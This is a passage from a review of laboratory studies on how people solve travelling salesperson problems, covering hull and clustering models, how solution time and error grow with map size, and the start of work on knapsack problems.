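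The reply also contains evidence for crossing avoidance. Thirteen of the tours in the experiment with 20 and 40 points had crossings, and in 11 of these the crossing came on the last line. On the 20-point maps, the crossing had become unavoidable after about eight lines on average. People seem to have delayed it as long as they could, which the team accepted as a sign that they avoid crossings locally.

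### Differences between people

If everyone's visual system supplies most of the answer, people should be about equally good at the task. The 1996 results suggested this, since a person's rank on one map barely correlated with their rank on another. But Vickers and colleagues found appreciable differences between participants, which correlated strongly with scores on Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. Best also found individual differences in both accuracy and speed.

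Small maps may explain part of the disagreement. When most people's routes are within a few per cent of the optimal length, one leg chosen badly by chance can change how people rank, and real differences in skill are hard to detect.

Van Rooij and colleagues approached the question by comparing age groups, on the assumption that seven-year-olds group dots visually much as adults do but reason less well. On random maps of 5, 10 and 15 points, tours were on average 6.3 per cent longer than the shortest possible at age 7, 3.6 per cent longer at age 12 and 2.0 per cent longer among university students. The students found the shortest tour 42 per cent of the time and the youngest children 20 per cent. Perception alone may therefore be enough for a fairly good tour, and reasoning may improve it. However, the groups had only about 20 people each, and the children may have been less patient or less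 sure of what "shortest" meant, despite a demonstration with straws.

Vickers's group had earlier asked some adults to draw the most attractive tour instead of the shortest. According to van Rooij and colleagues, about 30 per cent of these tours were identical to ones drawn by people trying to minimise length. But the attractive tours were longer on average, and some were spirals, so aiming for an attractive tour does not reliably produce a short one.

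### What the dispute settled

Both sides accepted that untrained adults come within a few per cent of the optimum on small maps, but they disagreed about how. Their debate showed that visiting hull points in order isn't good evidence that people use the hull to plan their route. Better evidence came later from *indentations*, the places where a tour leaves the boundary between two neighbouring hull points to collect interior ones. MacGregor (2012), in *Indentations and Starting Points in Traveling Sales Tour Problems*, used maps with two practically equal shortest tours, one with fewer indentations. Twenty people drew 60 of these shortest tours, 41 of which were the version with fewer indentations. Neither version has crossings, so crossing avoidance can't explain the preference, but working inwards from the hull would.

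The preference for fewer indentations is probably a by-product of how people draw, because when the same participants compared finished tours, they didn't judge those with fewer indentations to be shorter. However, MacGregor (2017), in *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*, found that people do tend to judge tours without crossings to be shorter, as van Rooij's group had assumed.

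The evidence for the specific hull model is weaker than the evidence for the general idea. The model matched people mainly on tour length, and any heuristic that produces near-optimal tours will come close on that measure. Tak, Plaisier and van Rooij (2008), in *Some Tours are More Equal than Others*, compared tour shapes instead and found systematic differences between the model and people on five of six maps. Best's recordings of mouse movements also differ from the model's process. People looked around the whole map at first but later moved only near the point they had reached, whereas the model keeps comparing each insertion with legs all over the map.

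On open routes, where the traveller doesn't have to return home, MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod (2006) found in *A Comparison of Heuristic and Human Performance on Open Versions* that a hull heuristic fitted people better than nearest neighbour or crossing avoidance. Sengupta, Mariescu-Istodor and Fränti (2018) objected in *Planning Your Route* that all three were simple methods that did worse than people, and concluded that the algorithm closest to human behaviour was still unknown. Yan and colleagues have since tested hull models on their 20 million tours. Other researchers start from clusters of nearby points, and in Best's model the hull runs through the centres of these clusters rather than the outermost points.

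## Laboratory studies of route drawing: grouping points into clusters

When a map has clear groups of points, a person can first decide the order of the groups and then the order of the points inside each. A map of 30 points has about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible tours. But if the points form five groups of six, there are 12 ways to tour the groups and 720 orders for the points in each, so someone who solved each part separately would have 12 + 5 × 720 = 3,612 possibilities to consider. The result may not be the shortest tour, because the best order within a group depends on where the route enters and leaves it.

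### The pyramid model

Graham, Joshi and Pizlo (2000), in *The traveling salesman problem*, took the idea further by putting the groups themselves into larger groups. Their model keeps several copies of the map, each blurrier than the one below, which together form a pyramid. It works as follows:

1. Blur the map by increasing amounts, so that neighbouring points merge into bright patches.
2. Mark the brightest spots in each copy. The blurriest copy has three, and each copy below has more, until the original map has one for every city.
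3. Join the three spots at the top, which have only one possible tour.
4. Go down a level and insert its spots into the tour, brightest first, each where it adds the least length.
5. Repeat step 4 until the tour runs through the cities themselves.

On maps of 6 to 30 cities, the model performed much as people did. Graham and colleagues also tried five standard algorithms and judged none of them an adequate model of human behaviour.

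People draw one leg of a route at a time, however, and see only a small part of a map sharply at once. *Traveling Salesman Problem* (Pizlo, Stefanov and colleagues, 2006) builds both limits into a "foveating" pyramid model, named after the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision. The model blurs the map and cuts it along the emptiest vertical or horizontal line. It repeats this within each part, using less blur, until each part contains one city. This produces a tree of clusters within clusters.

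The route starts as a loop between the centres of the two largest clusters. The model picks a random starting city and breaks up the clusters around it, so that the route passes through individual cities nearby but only through cluster centres farther away. Then it moves to the next city and breaks up the clusters ahead. It inserts each piece of a broken cluster where it adds the least length to the route, but only tries positions within k places of the current city. k ranges from 0 to 8 and represents how much a person searches.

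A simplified count shows why this needs little memory. Suppose there are 64 cities and every cluster splits into equal halves. At the starting city, the model stores that city, one neighbour, and clusters of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 cities. These seven items cover the whole map, and doubling the number of cities adds only one more. The finished part of the route is on the screen, so participants don't have to remember it. *Solving Large Problems with a Small Working Memory* (Pizlo and Stefanov, 2013) describes a later version that stores as few as two to five clusters at a time, in line with the known capacity of human working memory.

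The model's computation also grows slowly with the number of cities. Separating 64 cities takes 63 splits. If the model tries both pieces of each split in eight positions, it makes 63 × 2 × 8 = 1,008 trials. For 128 cities it makes 2,032, about twice as many. If it tried every position on the route, doubling the number of cities would roughly quadruple the trials. Building the tree takes slightly more than linear time, because larger maps have more levels and each level requires a pass through all the cities. Pizlo and colleagues estimate that total computation for n cities grows as n log n in most cases and n² in the worst case.

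The researchers tested the model against five people, three of whom had co-written the paper, on 100 maps of 6 to 50 cities. The best performer was a newcomer to the task who took longer than the others. The model matched each person's tour lengths closely, but the test favored the model, because for every person and map the researchers ran it with different values of k and kept the tour whose length was closest to the person's. They then treated the share of optimal tours as a further check with no free parameters, but this check isn't independent of the match in length, because a tour as short as an optimal one is itself optimal.

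### Overview and detail

Kong and Schunn (2007), in *Global vs. local information processing in visual/spatial problem solving*, tested how much people rely on an overview of the map. Twenty-eight graduate students drew tours of the same 20 maps, each with 10 to 100 points. One group could see the whole map throughout. The second group saw it at the start, could make notes, and chose an order for clusters a computer had identified. They then saw the points of only one cluster at a time. The third group also saw one cluster at a time, but without the preview.

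| Group | Average gap | Average thinking time |
|---|---|---|
| Whole map visible | 5% | 76 seconds |
| Preview, then one cluster at a time | 11% | 54 seconds |
| One cluster at a time | 16% | 42 seconds |

The preview helped, so people can evidently remember something useful about the overall layout. Kong and Schunn suggest that the second group still did worse than the first because the layout was too much to remember accurately. But the second group also had to finish each of the computer's clusters before seeing the next, and this may have ruled out the best tours.

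Some of the preview group's notes showed smooth curves through the clusters, and Kong and Schunn based a model on these curves. The model divides n points into 2√n clusters (20 clusters for 100 points) and draws a smooth loop through their centres. It then visits the points in their order along the loop, without using the clusters again.

To compare models with people, Kong and Schunn counted how often each pair of points was joined. The correlation with people's choices was 0.89 for their own model, 0.87 for MacGregor's sequential hull model and 0.77 for an improved version of the 2000 pyramid. These differences are hard to interpret. Nearest neighbour produced much longer tours than people but still scored 0.83, probably because most pairs of points are too far apart for any sensible solver to join. The pyramid program also draws the same tour every time, so it can't reproduce the variety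 in people's choices. The hull model's tours were about as long as people's on average, while Kong and Schunn's model had gaps about 4 percentage points larger than people's. On large maps its route zigzagged between points on either side of the loop.

### Do people follow their own clusters?

In both models, an algorithm finds the clusters, but people might see different ones or see them inconsistently. Marupudi, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Clustering as a precursor to efficient and near-optimal solution of small instances*, therefore had 42 people group the same 56 sets of points twice. They counted the pairs of points that a person put in the same group each time, and measured agreement as the number of pairs common to both groupings divided by the geometric mean of the two counts. Identical groupings score 1. If someone divides six points into two groups of three, then into groups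 of two and four by moving one point, the score is 4/√(6 × 7) ≈ 0.62. The average was 0.75, so people's groupings are fairly stable.

*Human visual clustering of point arrays* (Marupudi and Varma, 2024) also found that people group points reliably. One feature that characterised their clusters was the percentage of points on the convex hull, so the hull and cluster accounts may partly overlap.

Tours are also fairly repeatable. In *The role of clustering in the efficient solution of small Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues, 2021), 46 students solved 32 maps twice, and the two tours of a map shared 77 per cent of their legs on average. As the number of points rose, the overlap fell on evenly spread maps but not on clustered ones.

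The same laboratory then combined the two tasks. Marupudi, Harsch and colleagues (2022), in *Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem*, asked 67 students to circle the clusters on 40 maps of 10 to 30 points. After five minutes of arithmetic, the students drew tours of the same maps, half of them now upside down. For every tour, the researchers counted t, the number of legs between different clusters. A tour of c clusters needs at least c such legs, so they measured the departure from a person's own clusters as

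(t − c)/(n − c).

With 20 points in four clusters, a tour with four legs between clusters scores 0, and one with six scores 2/16 = 0.125.

The score was exactly 0 on 52 per cent of trials. It was 0 on 43 per cent of the evenly spread maps, which implies about 61 per cent of the clustered ones. Varma presented the 52 per cent result again in a 2025 talk, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem*. After the researchers allowed for the distance the mouse had to travel, the students took at least 50 milliseconds longer over legs between clusters than over legs within them.

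### Why a match is weak evidence

Short tours tend to visit clusters one at a time, whatever method the solver uses. Suppose two groups of three towns are 10 km apart at their closest, and no two towns in the same group are more than 1 km apart. A tour that crosses the gap twice has two legs of at most 12 km and four of at most 1 km, so it is at most 28 km long. A tour that crosses four times is at least 40 km long. Anyone who finds a reasonably short tour will therefore finish one group before starting the other, even without noticing the groups.

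The 2022 experiment demonstrates this directly. Marupudi and colleagues used Concorde to find the optimal tours and compared them with the students' clusters. Concorde doesn't look for clusters, but its tours matched the students' clusters about as well as the students' own tours did on the clustered maps, and better on the evenly spread maps.

Random tours almost never matched, but this is a very weak comparison because, with 30 points in five groups of six, only about one tour in two thousand trillion visits every group in a single stretch. Students' tours also followed their own clusters better than clusters drawn by a standard algorithm, which is more informative. But this may only be because people's clusters are better suited to short tours, as the Concorde result suggests.

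Another problem is that every student circled clusters before drawing any tours, which may have encouraged them to use clusters. But people don't group points identically every time, so some mismatches may come from a change in the clusters a person saw. A mismatch also isn't strong evidence against the pyramid model, since the 2006 version can insert two pieces of one cluster at different places on the route.

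### Tests that could separate the explanations

An improved study would compare each person's tour with their own clusters and with those other people drew on the same map. If people follow their own clusters more closely, even among tours of equal length, their own grouping is probably shaping the route. Half of the participants should draw their tours before their clusters.

Researchers could also use maps on which the shortest tour splits a cluster. For example, three pairs of towns might lie along a straight valley, at kilometres 0, 10 and 20, with the two towns in each pair 2 km apart on opposite sides. The shortest tour goes up one side and down the other, visiting the middle two towns on separate passes, and is 44 km long. A tour that keeps every pair together is at least 46.1 km long. People who followed the hull or avoided crossings would draw the 44 km tour, so a person who drew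 the longer one would probably be following clusters. Few people would do so on a map this simple, but larger maps could make the same choice less obvious.

*A comparison of human performance in figural and navigational versions* (Blaser and Wilber, 2013) used nine layouts to test the roles of nearest neighbour, clustering and the convex hull. People solved them on paper and by walking around a room. They did better when nearest neighbour gave the shortest route and worse when more points were inside the hull, so the results are not evidence for clustering in particular.

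Eye movements offer evidence about how people find a route. Kong, Schunn and Wallstrom (2010) compared participants' eye movements with those generated by a model. In *Eyetracking measures of performance on the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, Levy, Majmudar and colleagues (2025) tracked where people looked to learn whether they form an outline of the map before choosing a route. In an earlier study by the group, people did surprisingly well even when the display masked cues to the overall layout.

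Cherian, Haefner and Biro (2026), in *The Traveling Eyeball Problem*, recorded eye movements instead of having people draw routes. Participants looked at displays of 5 to 25 dots, and each dot vanished after they had fixated it for a tenth of a second. They did not have to find a short route, but the order in which they looked at the dots gave routes only 3 to 15 per cent longer than the shortest. Some of people's skill may therefore come from how their eyes move between points, without any deliberate plan for visiting clusters. The routes also ended closer to the best final dot than chance would predict, which suggests that people look a few steps ahead.

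### Where grouping helps less

If people rely on clusters, maps with evenly spread points should be harder to solve. In *Clustering, Randomness, and Regularity*, Dry, Preiss and Wagemans (2012) found that tours were best on highly clustered maps, worse on random ones and worst on very regular ones. In *Effects of Cluster Location on Human Performance on the Traveling Salesperson Problem*, MacGregor (2013) objected that the maps may also have differed in where their clusters were. In MacGregor's experiment, people solved maps faster and more accurately when a cluster was near the boundary than when the same cluster was more central.

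Evenly spaced points can be only slightly harder than clustered ones. In the 2021 experiment by Marupudi and colleagues, even spacing added 1.9 percentage points to the gap and had no detectable effect on time. People must either have another way to find good routes when clusters are unclear or see clusters in nearly even patterns too.

Points can also form lines instead of compact groups. The 2006 pyramid model cuts only vertically and horizontally, and Pizlo and colleagues acknowledged that it may handle long slanted strings of cities badly. Chen and Lyu reported in *Cognitive Decision-Making in TSP Tasks* (2025) that people plan routes along implied lines and do better when the lines are clearer. The differences in their 17 participants' gaps between maps with clearer and weaker lines were statistically significant but tiny.

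Obstacles make the task harder because points that look close together may be far apart by road, like two houses on opposite banks of a river. *Non-Euclidean Traveling Salesman Problem* (Saalweachter and Pizlo, 2008) found that people still drew near-optimal tours around simple obstacles, although the mental work appeared more complex. When obstacles changed the overall structure of the map, the tours were no longer near-optimal.

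Haxhimusa, Pizlo and Catrambone (2010), in *Non-Euclidean visual traveling salesman problem*, proposed a pyramid model for problems with obstacles or on three-dimensional surfaces. The model calculates the shortest paths between cities around the obstacles or over the surface, then uses the path lengths to group the cities into clusters. They left the comparison with people for later, so the proposal is not evidence that people can do the same by eye.

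An unfamiliar distance rule does not necessarily make people draw poor tours. Walwyn and Navarro (2010), in *Minimal paths in the city block*, found that people drew near-optimal tours even when distance was the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances, as on a street grid. This sum is never more than 1.41 times the straight-line distance, so groups that look close together remain close together.

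The visual layout helps much less when the best route depends on something other than distance. Sajedinia, Pizlo and Hélie (2019), in *Investigating the role of the visual system in solving the traveling salesperson problem*, gave 91 students maps of 50 cities. In one condition, half the cities were red and half blue, and travel between colours counted as twice the distance. A detour can then count as shorter than a direct trip. Going directly from a red city to a blue one 10 km away counts as 20 km, but stopping at another red city 9 km along the way counts as 9 + 2 = 11 km.

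| Condition | People's average gap | Pyramid model's gap |
|---|---|---|
| One colour | 12.6% | 14.2% |
| Two colours, no extra cost | 12.7% | 14.2% |
| Two colours, double cost between them | 20.7% | 34.5% |

The colours alone made no difference, so the extra cost must explain the worse tours. Sajedinia and colleagues concluded that people need something besides the visual system for this version. The model's poor result adds little support for this conclusion, since the researchers had programmed it to ignore the extra cost. People beat the model by taking the cost into account, but the experiment doesn't show how they did this.

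*Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes in solving Euclidean and non-metric traveling salesperson problems* (Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues, 2026) examined individual strategies under the same colour rule. Gaps ranged from 3 to 32 per cent, a much wider spread than on ordinary maps. Several people finished one colour before starting the other and so changed colour only twice, while one person averaged 22 changes. A pyramid model that grouped cities by position and applied the colour rule only when inserting them did worse than most people.

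A second version first placed the cities in an imaginary three-dimensional space where straight-line distances approximated the travel costs. It behaved like the people who changed colour only twice and, after the researchers adjusted its settings, like those who changed more often. It therefore describes the tours well, but people seem unlikely to rearrange 50 cities this way in their heads. The person with a 3 per cent gap evidently had a good method that most of the others didn't find.

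## How time and error grow with the number of cities

In experiments, people solving the TSP take roughly twice as long for twice as many cities, but the tours they find at this speed are longer than the shortest possible. Searching for the shortest tour could make the time grow much faster. If a 10-city map took someone 23 seconds and each additional city doubled the work, a 20-city map would take more than six hours.

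### Timing people on up to 120 cities

In the experiment behind their first pyramid model, Graham and colleagues found that average solution time rose linearly with the number of cities, from 6 to 30. The evidence was thin because there were only six participants, as Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006) pointed out in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*. Three of the six were members of Graham's team, who worked to a deadline, while the other three took as long as they liked. Pizlo and colleagues later got the same result with five people and up to 50 cities.

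Dry's group ran a larger test in which 40 people each drew one tour at every size from 10 to 120 cities, in steps of 10. The researchers generated 10,000 random maps of each size and chose 20 with typical numbers of hull points and possible crossings. Participants had no time limit, and after each map they learned how much longer their tour was than an estimated optimum.

The best-fitting line for average time was 6.3 seconds plus 1.71 seconds per city, or about 23 seconds for 10 cities and three and a half minutes for 120. The gap rose at first, then levelled off at around 11 per cent on maps of more than 70 cities. The true gap may be slightly larger, because the heuristic used to estimate the optimum may not always have found the shortest tour.

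Some of this time is spent moving the mouse, which could hide how fast planning time grows. On a screen of fixed size, adding cities shortens the distances between them, so each movement takes less time. Total time could therefore grow linearly even if planning time grew faster. To check, Dry's group had five other people trace finished tours as quickly as they could, and subtracted the tracing times. The remaining "decision time" still grew almost linearly, by 1.07 seconds per city. The subtraction assumes that people don't plan while they move. If they do, it underestimates decision time, though the growth may still be close to linear.

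### Comparing growth curves

Many curves look straight over a short range, so Dry and colleagues compared six formulas of the form

time = a × f(n) + b,

where n is the number of cities and f(n) is the growth in the number of steps that some known method needs. For each formula, they chose the a and b that fitted best and added up the squared errors at the 12 map sizes, giving more weight to averages they had measured more precisely. They then calculated the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises formulas with more adjustable numbers:

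BIC = weighted squared error + P ln N.

All six formulas have two adjustable numbers (P = 2) and are fitted to 12 data points (N = 12), so each gets the same penalty of about 5, and the ranking depends only on fit. If two formulas differ in BIC by D, the data support the one with the lower score more strongly by a factor of about e^(D/2). For total time, the line scores 11.37 and the quadratic curve 53.41, a difference of 42.04, so the factor in favour of the line is e^21.02, or about 1.3 billion.

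| Growth with n | Total time: BIC | Total time: factor behind best | Decision time: BIC | Decision time: factor behind best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 11.37 | best | 13.32 | 2.4 |
| n ln n | 11.63 | 1.1 | 11.57 | best |
| n² | 53.41 | 1.3 billion | 27.17 | 2,400 |
| n² ln n | 70.73 | 8 trillion | 34.73 | 110,000 |

The other two formulas, n³ and n³ ln n, did even worse. The quadratic and steeper curves also imply a fixed overhead of more than 30 seconds, longer than people needed for a whole 10-city map. The data can't distinguish n from n ln n, because their predicted times would differ by only about 11 seconds at 120 cities. A second experiment with 70 people slightly favoured n ln n, the growth rate that Pizlo's group estimated for its pyramid model in most cases.

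The factor of a billion is weaker evidence than it seems, because it only compares a straight line with a pure quadratic curve. A line with a slight upward bend wasn't tested. Inserting points into the hull takes about n² ln n steps on a computer that does one thing at a time, but the visual system processes a whole display at once, so a person using the same method could be faster. Dry and colleagues acknowledged that perhaps only the later stage of linking cities one by one should count towards the growth rate. If so, their timings don't rule out the hull account.

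The timings are also averages over ordinary random maps, as Pizlo and colleagues noted, and the worst map of each size must take at least as long as the average one. NP-hardness is about worst cases, so even an average time that grew exactly linearly with the number of cities wouldn't conflict with it.

### Twenty million tours of small maps

The WeChat experiment by Yan and colleagues covers a narrower range of sizes but has far more data, with 30,000 maps at each of five sizes.

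| Cities | Average length (optimum = 1) | Shortest tour by anyone (optimum = 1) | Average time | Time per city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.062 | 1.000 | 3.5 s | 0.35 s |
| 12 | 1.072 | 1.000 | 4.3 s | 0.36 s |
| 15 | 1.084 | 1.000 | 5.3 s | 0.35 s |
| 19 | 1.098 | 1.001 | 6.7 s | 0.35 s |
| 24 | 1.110 | 1.003 | 8.7 s | 0.36 s |

The time per city is almost exactly constant, while the average gap nearly doubles. The gap grows more slowly as the number of cities rises, from half a percentage point per extra city between 10 and 12 cities to a quarter of a point between 19 and 24.

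The WeChat players were about five times faster per city than the Adelaide participants. In Adelaide, even tracing a finished tour took about 0.64 seconds per city, longer than the WeChat players took to plan and draw one. The equipment explains part of this, since the Adelaide participants had to drag a mouse from each city to the next. But the WeChat players' gap also reached 11 per cent at 24 cities, whereas the Adelaide group's levelled off at 11 per cent only above 70 cities. Time per city seems to be steady within an experiment but to depend heavily on the conditions.

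Players spent longest on the first city and moved quickly through the rest, which Yan and colleagues interpret as planning first and drawing afterwards. Some of the initial delay may be time spent looking at a new map and finding the marked starting city.

### Which programs draw like people

The researchers used the same data to test which programs produce tours resembling people's. They compared each program's tour with every human tour of the same map on five measures, including the share of legs in common, the order of the cities, and how far apart two travellers would get if they followed the two routes at the same time. They put each measure on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the five. For reference, they scored one randomly chosen person's tour in the same way.

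| Source of the tour | Legs shared with human tours | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 43.6% | 0.447 |
| Hull, largest angle | 56.1% | 0.445 |
| Hull, cheapest insertion | 57.1% | 0.449 |
| Another person | 50.3% | 0.547 |
| Concorde (the shortest tour) | 58.0% | 0.592 |
| Network trained on optimal tours, then by reinforcement, best of 100 | 57.6% | 0.600 |
| Network trained on human tours | 57.5% | 0.600 |

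On the overall score, all three classic heuristics resembled people's tours less than another person's tour did, and Yan and colleagues conclude that the heuristics miss much of what people do. But on shared legs, both hull methods scored clearly higher than the other person, and cheapest insertion came within a percentage point of Concorde. The hull methods scored lower than the other person on measures that depend on the order of the cities, possibly because the tours started at different cities. For example, the sequences 1-2-3-4-5 and 3-4-5-1-2 describe the same closed tour and share every leg, but they differ in every position. The researchers compared each pair of tours in both directions, but they don't describe aligning the starting cities of the hull tours. The overall score is therefore weak evidence against the hull account.

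The neural networks in the comparison, called pointer networks, take in the coordinates of the cities and choose one unvisited city at a time. The best one was trained first on optimal tours and then by reinforcement learning, in which it generated its own tours and received a higher reward for shorter ones. For each test map, the network generated N tours and the researchers kept the shortest, a method called best-of-N sampling. The score rose from 0.565 with one tour to 0.593 with ten and 0.600 with a hundred. The network's training included no human tours, but its result matched that of a network trained on them.

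Yan and colleagues suggest that people may work similarly, combining learned knowledge of good tours with some search. The overall scores do little to support this, since Concorde, which learns nothing, reached 0.592. Any very short tour will resemble people's tours fairly closely, and more closely than another person's tour does, because people make mistakes in different places.

The flaws in people's tours provide better evidence. Concorde's tours never cross themselves and always follow hull order, but people's tours sometimes break these rules. The best network's tours reproduced more of these flaws. On a combined measure of eight geometric features, they also had a correlation of 0.58 with tours from the network trained on human data, which served as the benchmark in place of the human tours themselves. The two networks have the same design and size, so some of the flaws they share may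 come from the design.

Best-of-100 sampling is also unlikely to be literally what people do. Someone who finishes a 24-city map in 8.7 seconds would have to imagine and compare more than ten complete tours a second, even if drawing took no time. People also don't usually study thousands of optimal tours. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and suggest that people might learn from small problems whose best solutions are easy to find.

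### Time limits, feedback and second attempts

The WeChat tours are a baseline for quick, routine work, since the prizes rewarded quantity and players got no feedback. The data contain about 520,000 blocks of 40 maps, and each block took around five minutes. If the 300 or so prizewinners each week did most of the drawing, they played for up to nine hours to win 25 yuan. The average player used less than a fifth of the two seconds allowed per city, so the limit can't have held them back directly, but the penalty for running out of time may still have encouraged haste.

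Acuña and Parada (2010) studied people with nearly the opposite incentives in *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*. Computing students at the University of Santiago in Chile entered a two-week "Traveling Salesman Championship". The game showed the gap after every attempt, let players retry a map as often as they liked, and ranked them by their best tours. The 28 maps came from earlier experiments by MacGregor and Ormerod and by van Rooij's group, so none had more than 20 cities.

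Players' first attempts were on average 3.9 per cent too long, and their last attempts were 1.2 per cent too long. Players made an average of 230 attempts each, about eight per map, and practised for 2.6 hours in total.

Part of this improvement comes from the study's design. The game didn't let players move on to a new map until they were within 5 per cent of the optimum, so even someone whose tours varied at random would usually stop on a good one. The analysis also covers only the 28 of 68 entrants who met that standard on every map, and they were probably more skilled or persistent than the rest.

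To find out whether players were improving their tours or just trying their luck, Acuña and Parada looked at what they changed. For each new attempt, they compared it with the player's best tour so far and calculated

move quality = (share of kept legs that are in the optimal tour) − (share of removed legs that are in it).

Suppose a player keeps seven legs of a 10-city tour, six of which are optimal, and removes three, one of which is optimal. The move quality is 6/7 − 1/3 ≈ 0.52. Changing legs at random would average about zero. The players averaged 0.38, so they were much more likely to remove bad legs than good ones, although the game told them only the total length. Move quality fell slightly as players retried the same map, which the researchers took as a sign that they were running out of ideas.

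Players who made more attempts ended up with much better tours. The correlation between number of attempts and final gap was −0.96, but players chose how much to practise, so motivation may explain some of the correlation.

The table compares average gaps on small maps under different conditions.

| Experiment | Conditions | Cities | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | paid for quantity, no feedback | 10 | 6.2% |
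| Pizlo and colleagues | asked for the shortest tour, speed not stressed | 10 | under 1% |
| Acuña and Parada, first attempts | ranked by length, with feedback | 20 or fewer | 3.9% |
| Acuña and Parada, last attempts | the same, after retries | 20 or fewer | 1.2% |

The large differences can't be attributed to feedback or time alone, because the maps and participants also differed, and three of Pizlo's five participants were researchers on the study. Measuring the effect of feedback would require randomly assigning people to receive it or not, on the same maps. A program with a gap of 3 per cent on 10-city maps would comfortably beat the average WeChat player but lose to Pizlo's participants.

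### Constant effort and falling accuracy

Pizlo's participants spent about the same time per city on 10-city and 50-city maps. They found the shortest tour on 60 to 85 per cent of the 10-city maps, but in only 3 of 125 attempts on the 50-city maps. Linear time therefore doesn't mean that people have found an efficient way to solve an NP-hard problem, because they usually don't find the shortest tour on larger maps.

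The chance of completing a tour without a mistake falls as the number of cities grows, even if people are equally careful throughout. If someone has a 70 per cent chance of getting through ten cities without a mistake, their chance of getting through five such stretches in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. Pizlo's participants did worse than that on 50 cities, so mistakes must also have become more likely per city, or harder to avoid where the stretches join.

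Yan and colleagues measured care at each step more directly. At every point in a tour, they ignored earlier mistakes and checked whether the player's next choice belonged to a best route through the remaining cities. Guessing gets easier as fewer cities remain, so they expressed the result as a share of the possible improvement over chance. For example, with five cities left, a random choice has a 20 per cent chance of being the city on the best route. If players choose that city 80 per cent of the time, they score (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 75 per cent. The actual score dipped slightly at the second city, then rose to a high level and stayed there. Players evidently stayed careful throughout a tour, and larger maps led to more mistakes because they required more choices.

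The gap can level off, as it did at 11 per cent in Adelaide, even if mistakes keep accumulating, because it is a percentage of the shortest tour, which also gets longer. *The Traveling Salesman and Related Stochastic Problems* (Percus, 1997) gives the length of the shortest tour on large random maps as about 0.712 × √(n × area), where n is the number of cities. Four times as many cities in the same area make the shortest tour twice as long, so the average leg is half as long. Someone who makes one mistake every ten cities, each adding about one average leg, therefore has a gap of 10 per cent however many cities there are.

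Small maps have lower percentage gaps, probably because a larger share of their points lie on the hull. In the Adelaide experiment, a typical random map of 10 points had 6 on the hull, while one of 120 points had only 12 or 13. The gap should rise with the share of interior points, but more slowly on larger maps, and both experiments show this pattern.

People therefore avoid exponential growth in time by accepting longer tours, as heuristic programs do. On small maps, the percentage by which their tours exceed the optimum grows as cities are added. On larger maps it may stay level, but an exactly optimal tour becomes very unlikely. The calculation that a million times more computing power adds only 20 cities doesn't apply to solvers that accept longer tours.

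### Beyond 120 cities

Varma's 2025 talk *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Human Cognition for Solving the Travelling Salesperson Problem* claimed that, on maps of up to 120 points, people come within 10 per cent of the optimum in linear time. Hardly anyone has tested people on larger maps.

The main exception is an online game with 10 to 196 points, described in *PathGame* (Dumnić, Dupljanin and colleagues, 2019). Its results are hard to apply to the other experiments because the task was different. The points lay on a 15-by-15 grid, distance was measured along the grid lines, as on city streets, and the instructions told players to connect the points as quickly as they could. Players added a point to the tour just by moving the mouse over it, so one sweep could collect a whole row.

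The 164 players took about 21 seconds on average, regardless of the number of points. On maps of up to 150 points, a logarithmic curve fitted their times best, but a straight line fitted almost as well, with a typical error of 11.72 seconds compared with 11.66. Above about 150 points, many players stopped looking for a route and followed a fixed pattern across the grid.

Sweeping back and forth was a sensible response to these maps. With 150 or more points, at least two-thirds of the grid is full, so a sweep reaches most points from a neighbouring one and wastes little distance. The largest maps may therefore have been among the easiest. This method doesn't work as well for random points in open space.

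Across all map sizes, players' tours averaged 7,095 pixels, against 6,303 for the simulated annealing program that Dumnić and colleagues used to approximate the optimum. The difference of about 13 per cent is an unreliable measure of how far players were from the optimum, because on the larger maps the program couldn't improve on the nearest-neighbour tours it started from.

If the trends from Adelaide continued, a person would take just under half an hour on a 1,000-city map, and the tour would still be about 11 per cent longer than the optimum. Both estimates could easily be wrong. People may tire, lose track of the overall layout or fail to see dense groups of points clearly, and any of these could make the gap grow again. They might also start using simple patterns, as the PathGame players did, and become faster but less accurate. A useful test would give people random maps of several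 hundred cities, reward short tours, and use Concorde to find the optimum.

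## Experiments on knapsack, satisfiability and vertex cover

People drawing tours can easily see the outline of a map and its clusters, which helps them a lot. Many NP-hard problems offer no such visual help. Researchers have tested people on three of them, and the results show how far people's skill at the TSP carries over without it.

### Packing a knapsack

Suppose a knapsack has a weight limit of 10, and the aim is to pack the most valuable set from three items. One item is worth 10 and weighs 6, and the other two are each worth 7 and weigh 5. The best choice is the two lighter items, which together are worth 14 and weigh exactly 10.

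In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight knapsack instances with 10 or 12 items each. Participants clicked items in and out of the knapsack on a screen that added up the values and weights. They had up to four minutes and tried every instance twice. They found the optimum in 37.4 per cent of attempts, but the average knapsack they submitted was worth 97.4 per cent of the best one.

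The room for improvement depends on which of the two figures matters. A solver that always found the optimum would be right more than two and a half times as often as these people, but its knapsacks would be worth less than 3 per cent more. Filling the knapsack at random until nothing else fits gives 85.3 per cent of the best value on average, so people closed about four-fifths of the gap between random packing and the optimum. They also had little reason to do better, because they earned up to $4 an attempt in proportion to value, and the average shortfall cost them about ten cents.

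People tended to come closest to the best value on the instances they solved least often, with a correlation of 0.84. One plausible reason is that some instances have many packings almost as good as the best one, which makes it easy to get close but hard to find the optimum. With only eight instances, though, one or two unusual ones could produce much of this correlation.

### Sahni-k

The obvious heuristic for the knapsack problem is the greedy one, which takes items in order of value per unit of weight, from highest to lowest, and skips any that don't fit. In the example, it starts with the item worth 10, because 10/6 ≈ 1.67 is more than 7/5 = 1.4. That leaves 4 units of capacity, so nothing else fits, and the total is 10 instead of 14.

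Sahni's algorithm repairs such mistakes by forcing some items in first:

1. Put k of the items into the knapsack.
2. Fill the remaining space greedily.
3. Repeat this for every possible set of k items, and keep the best result.

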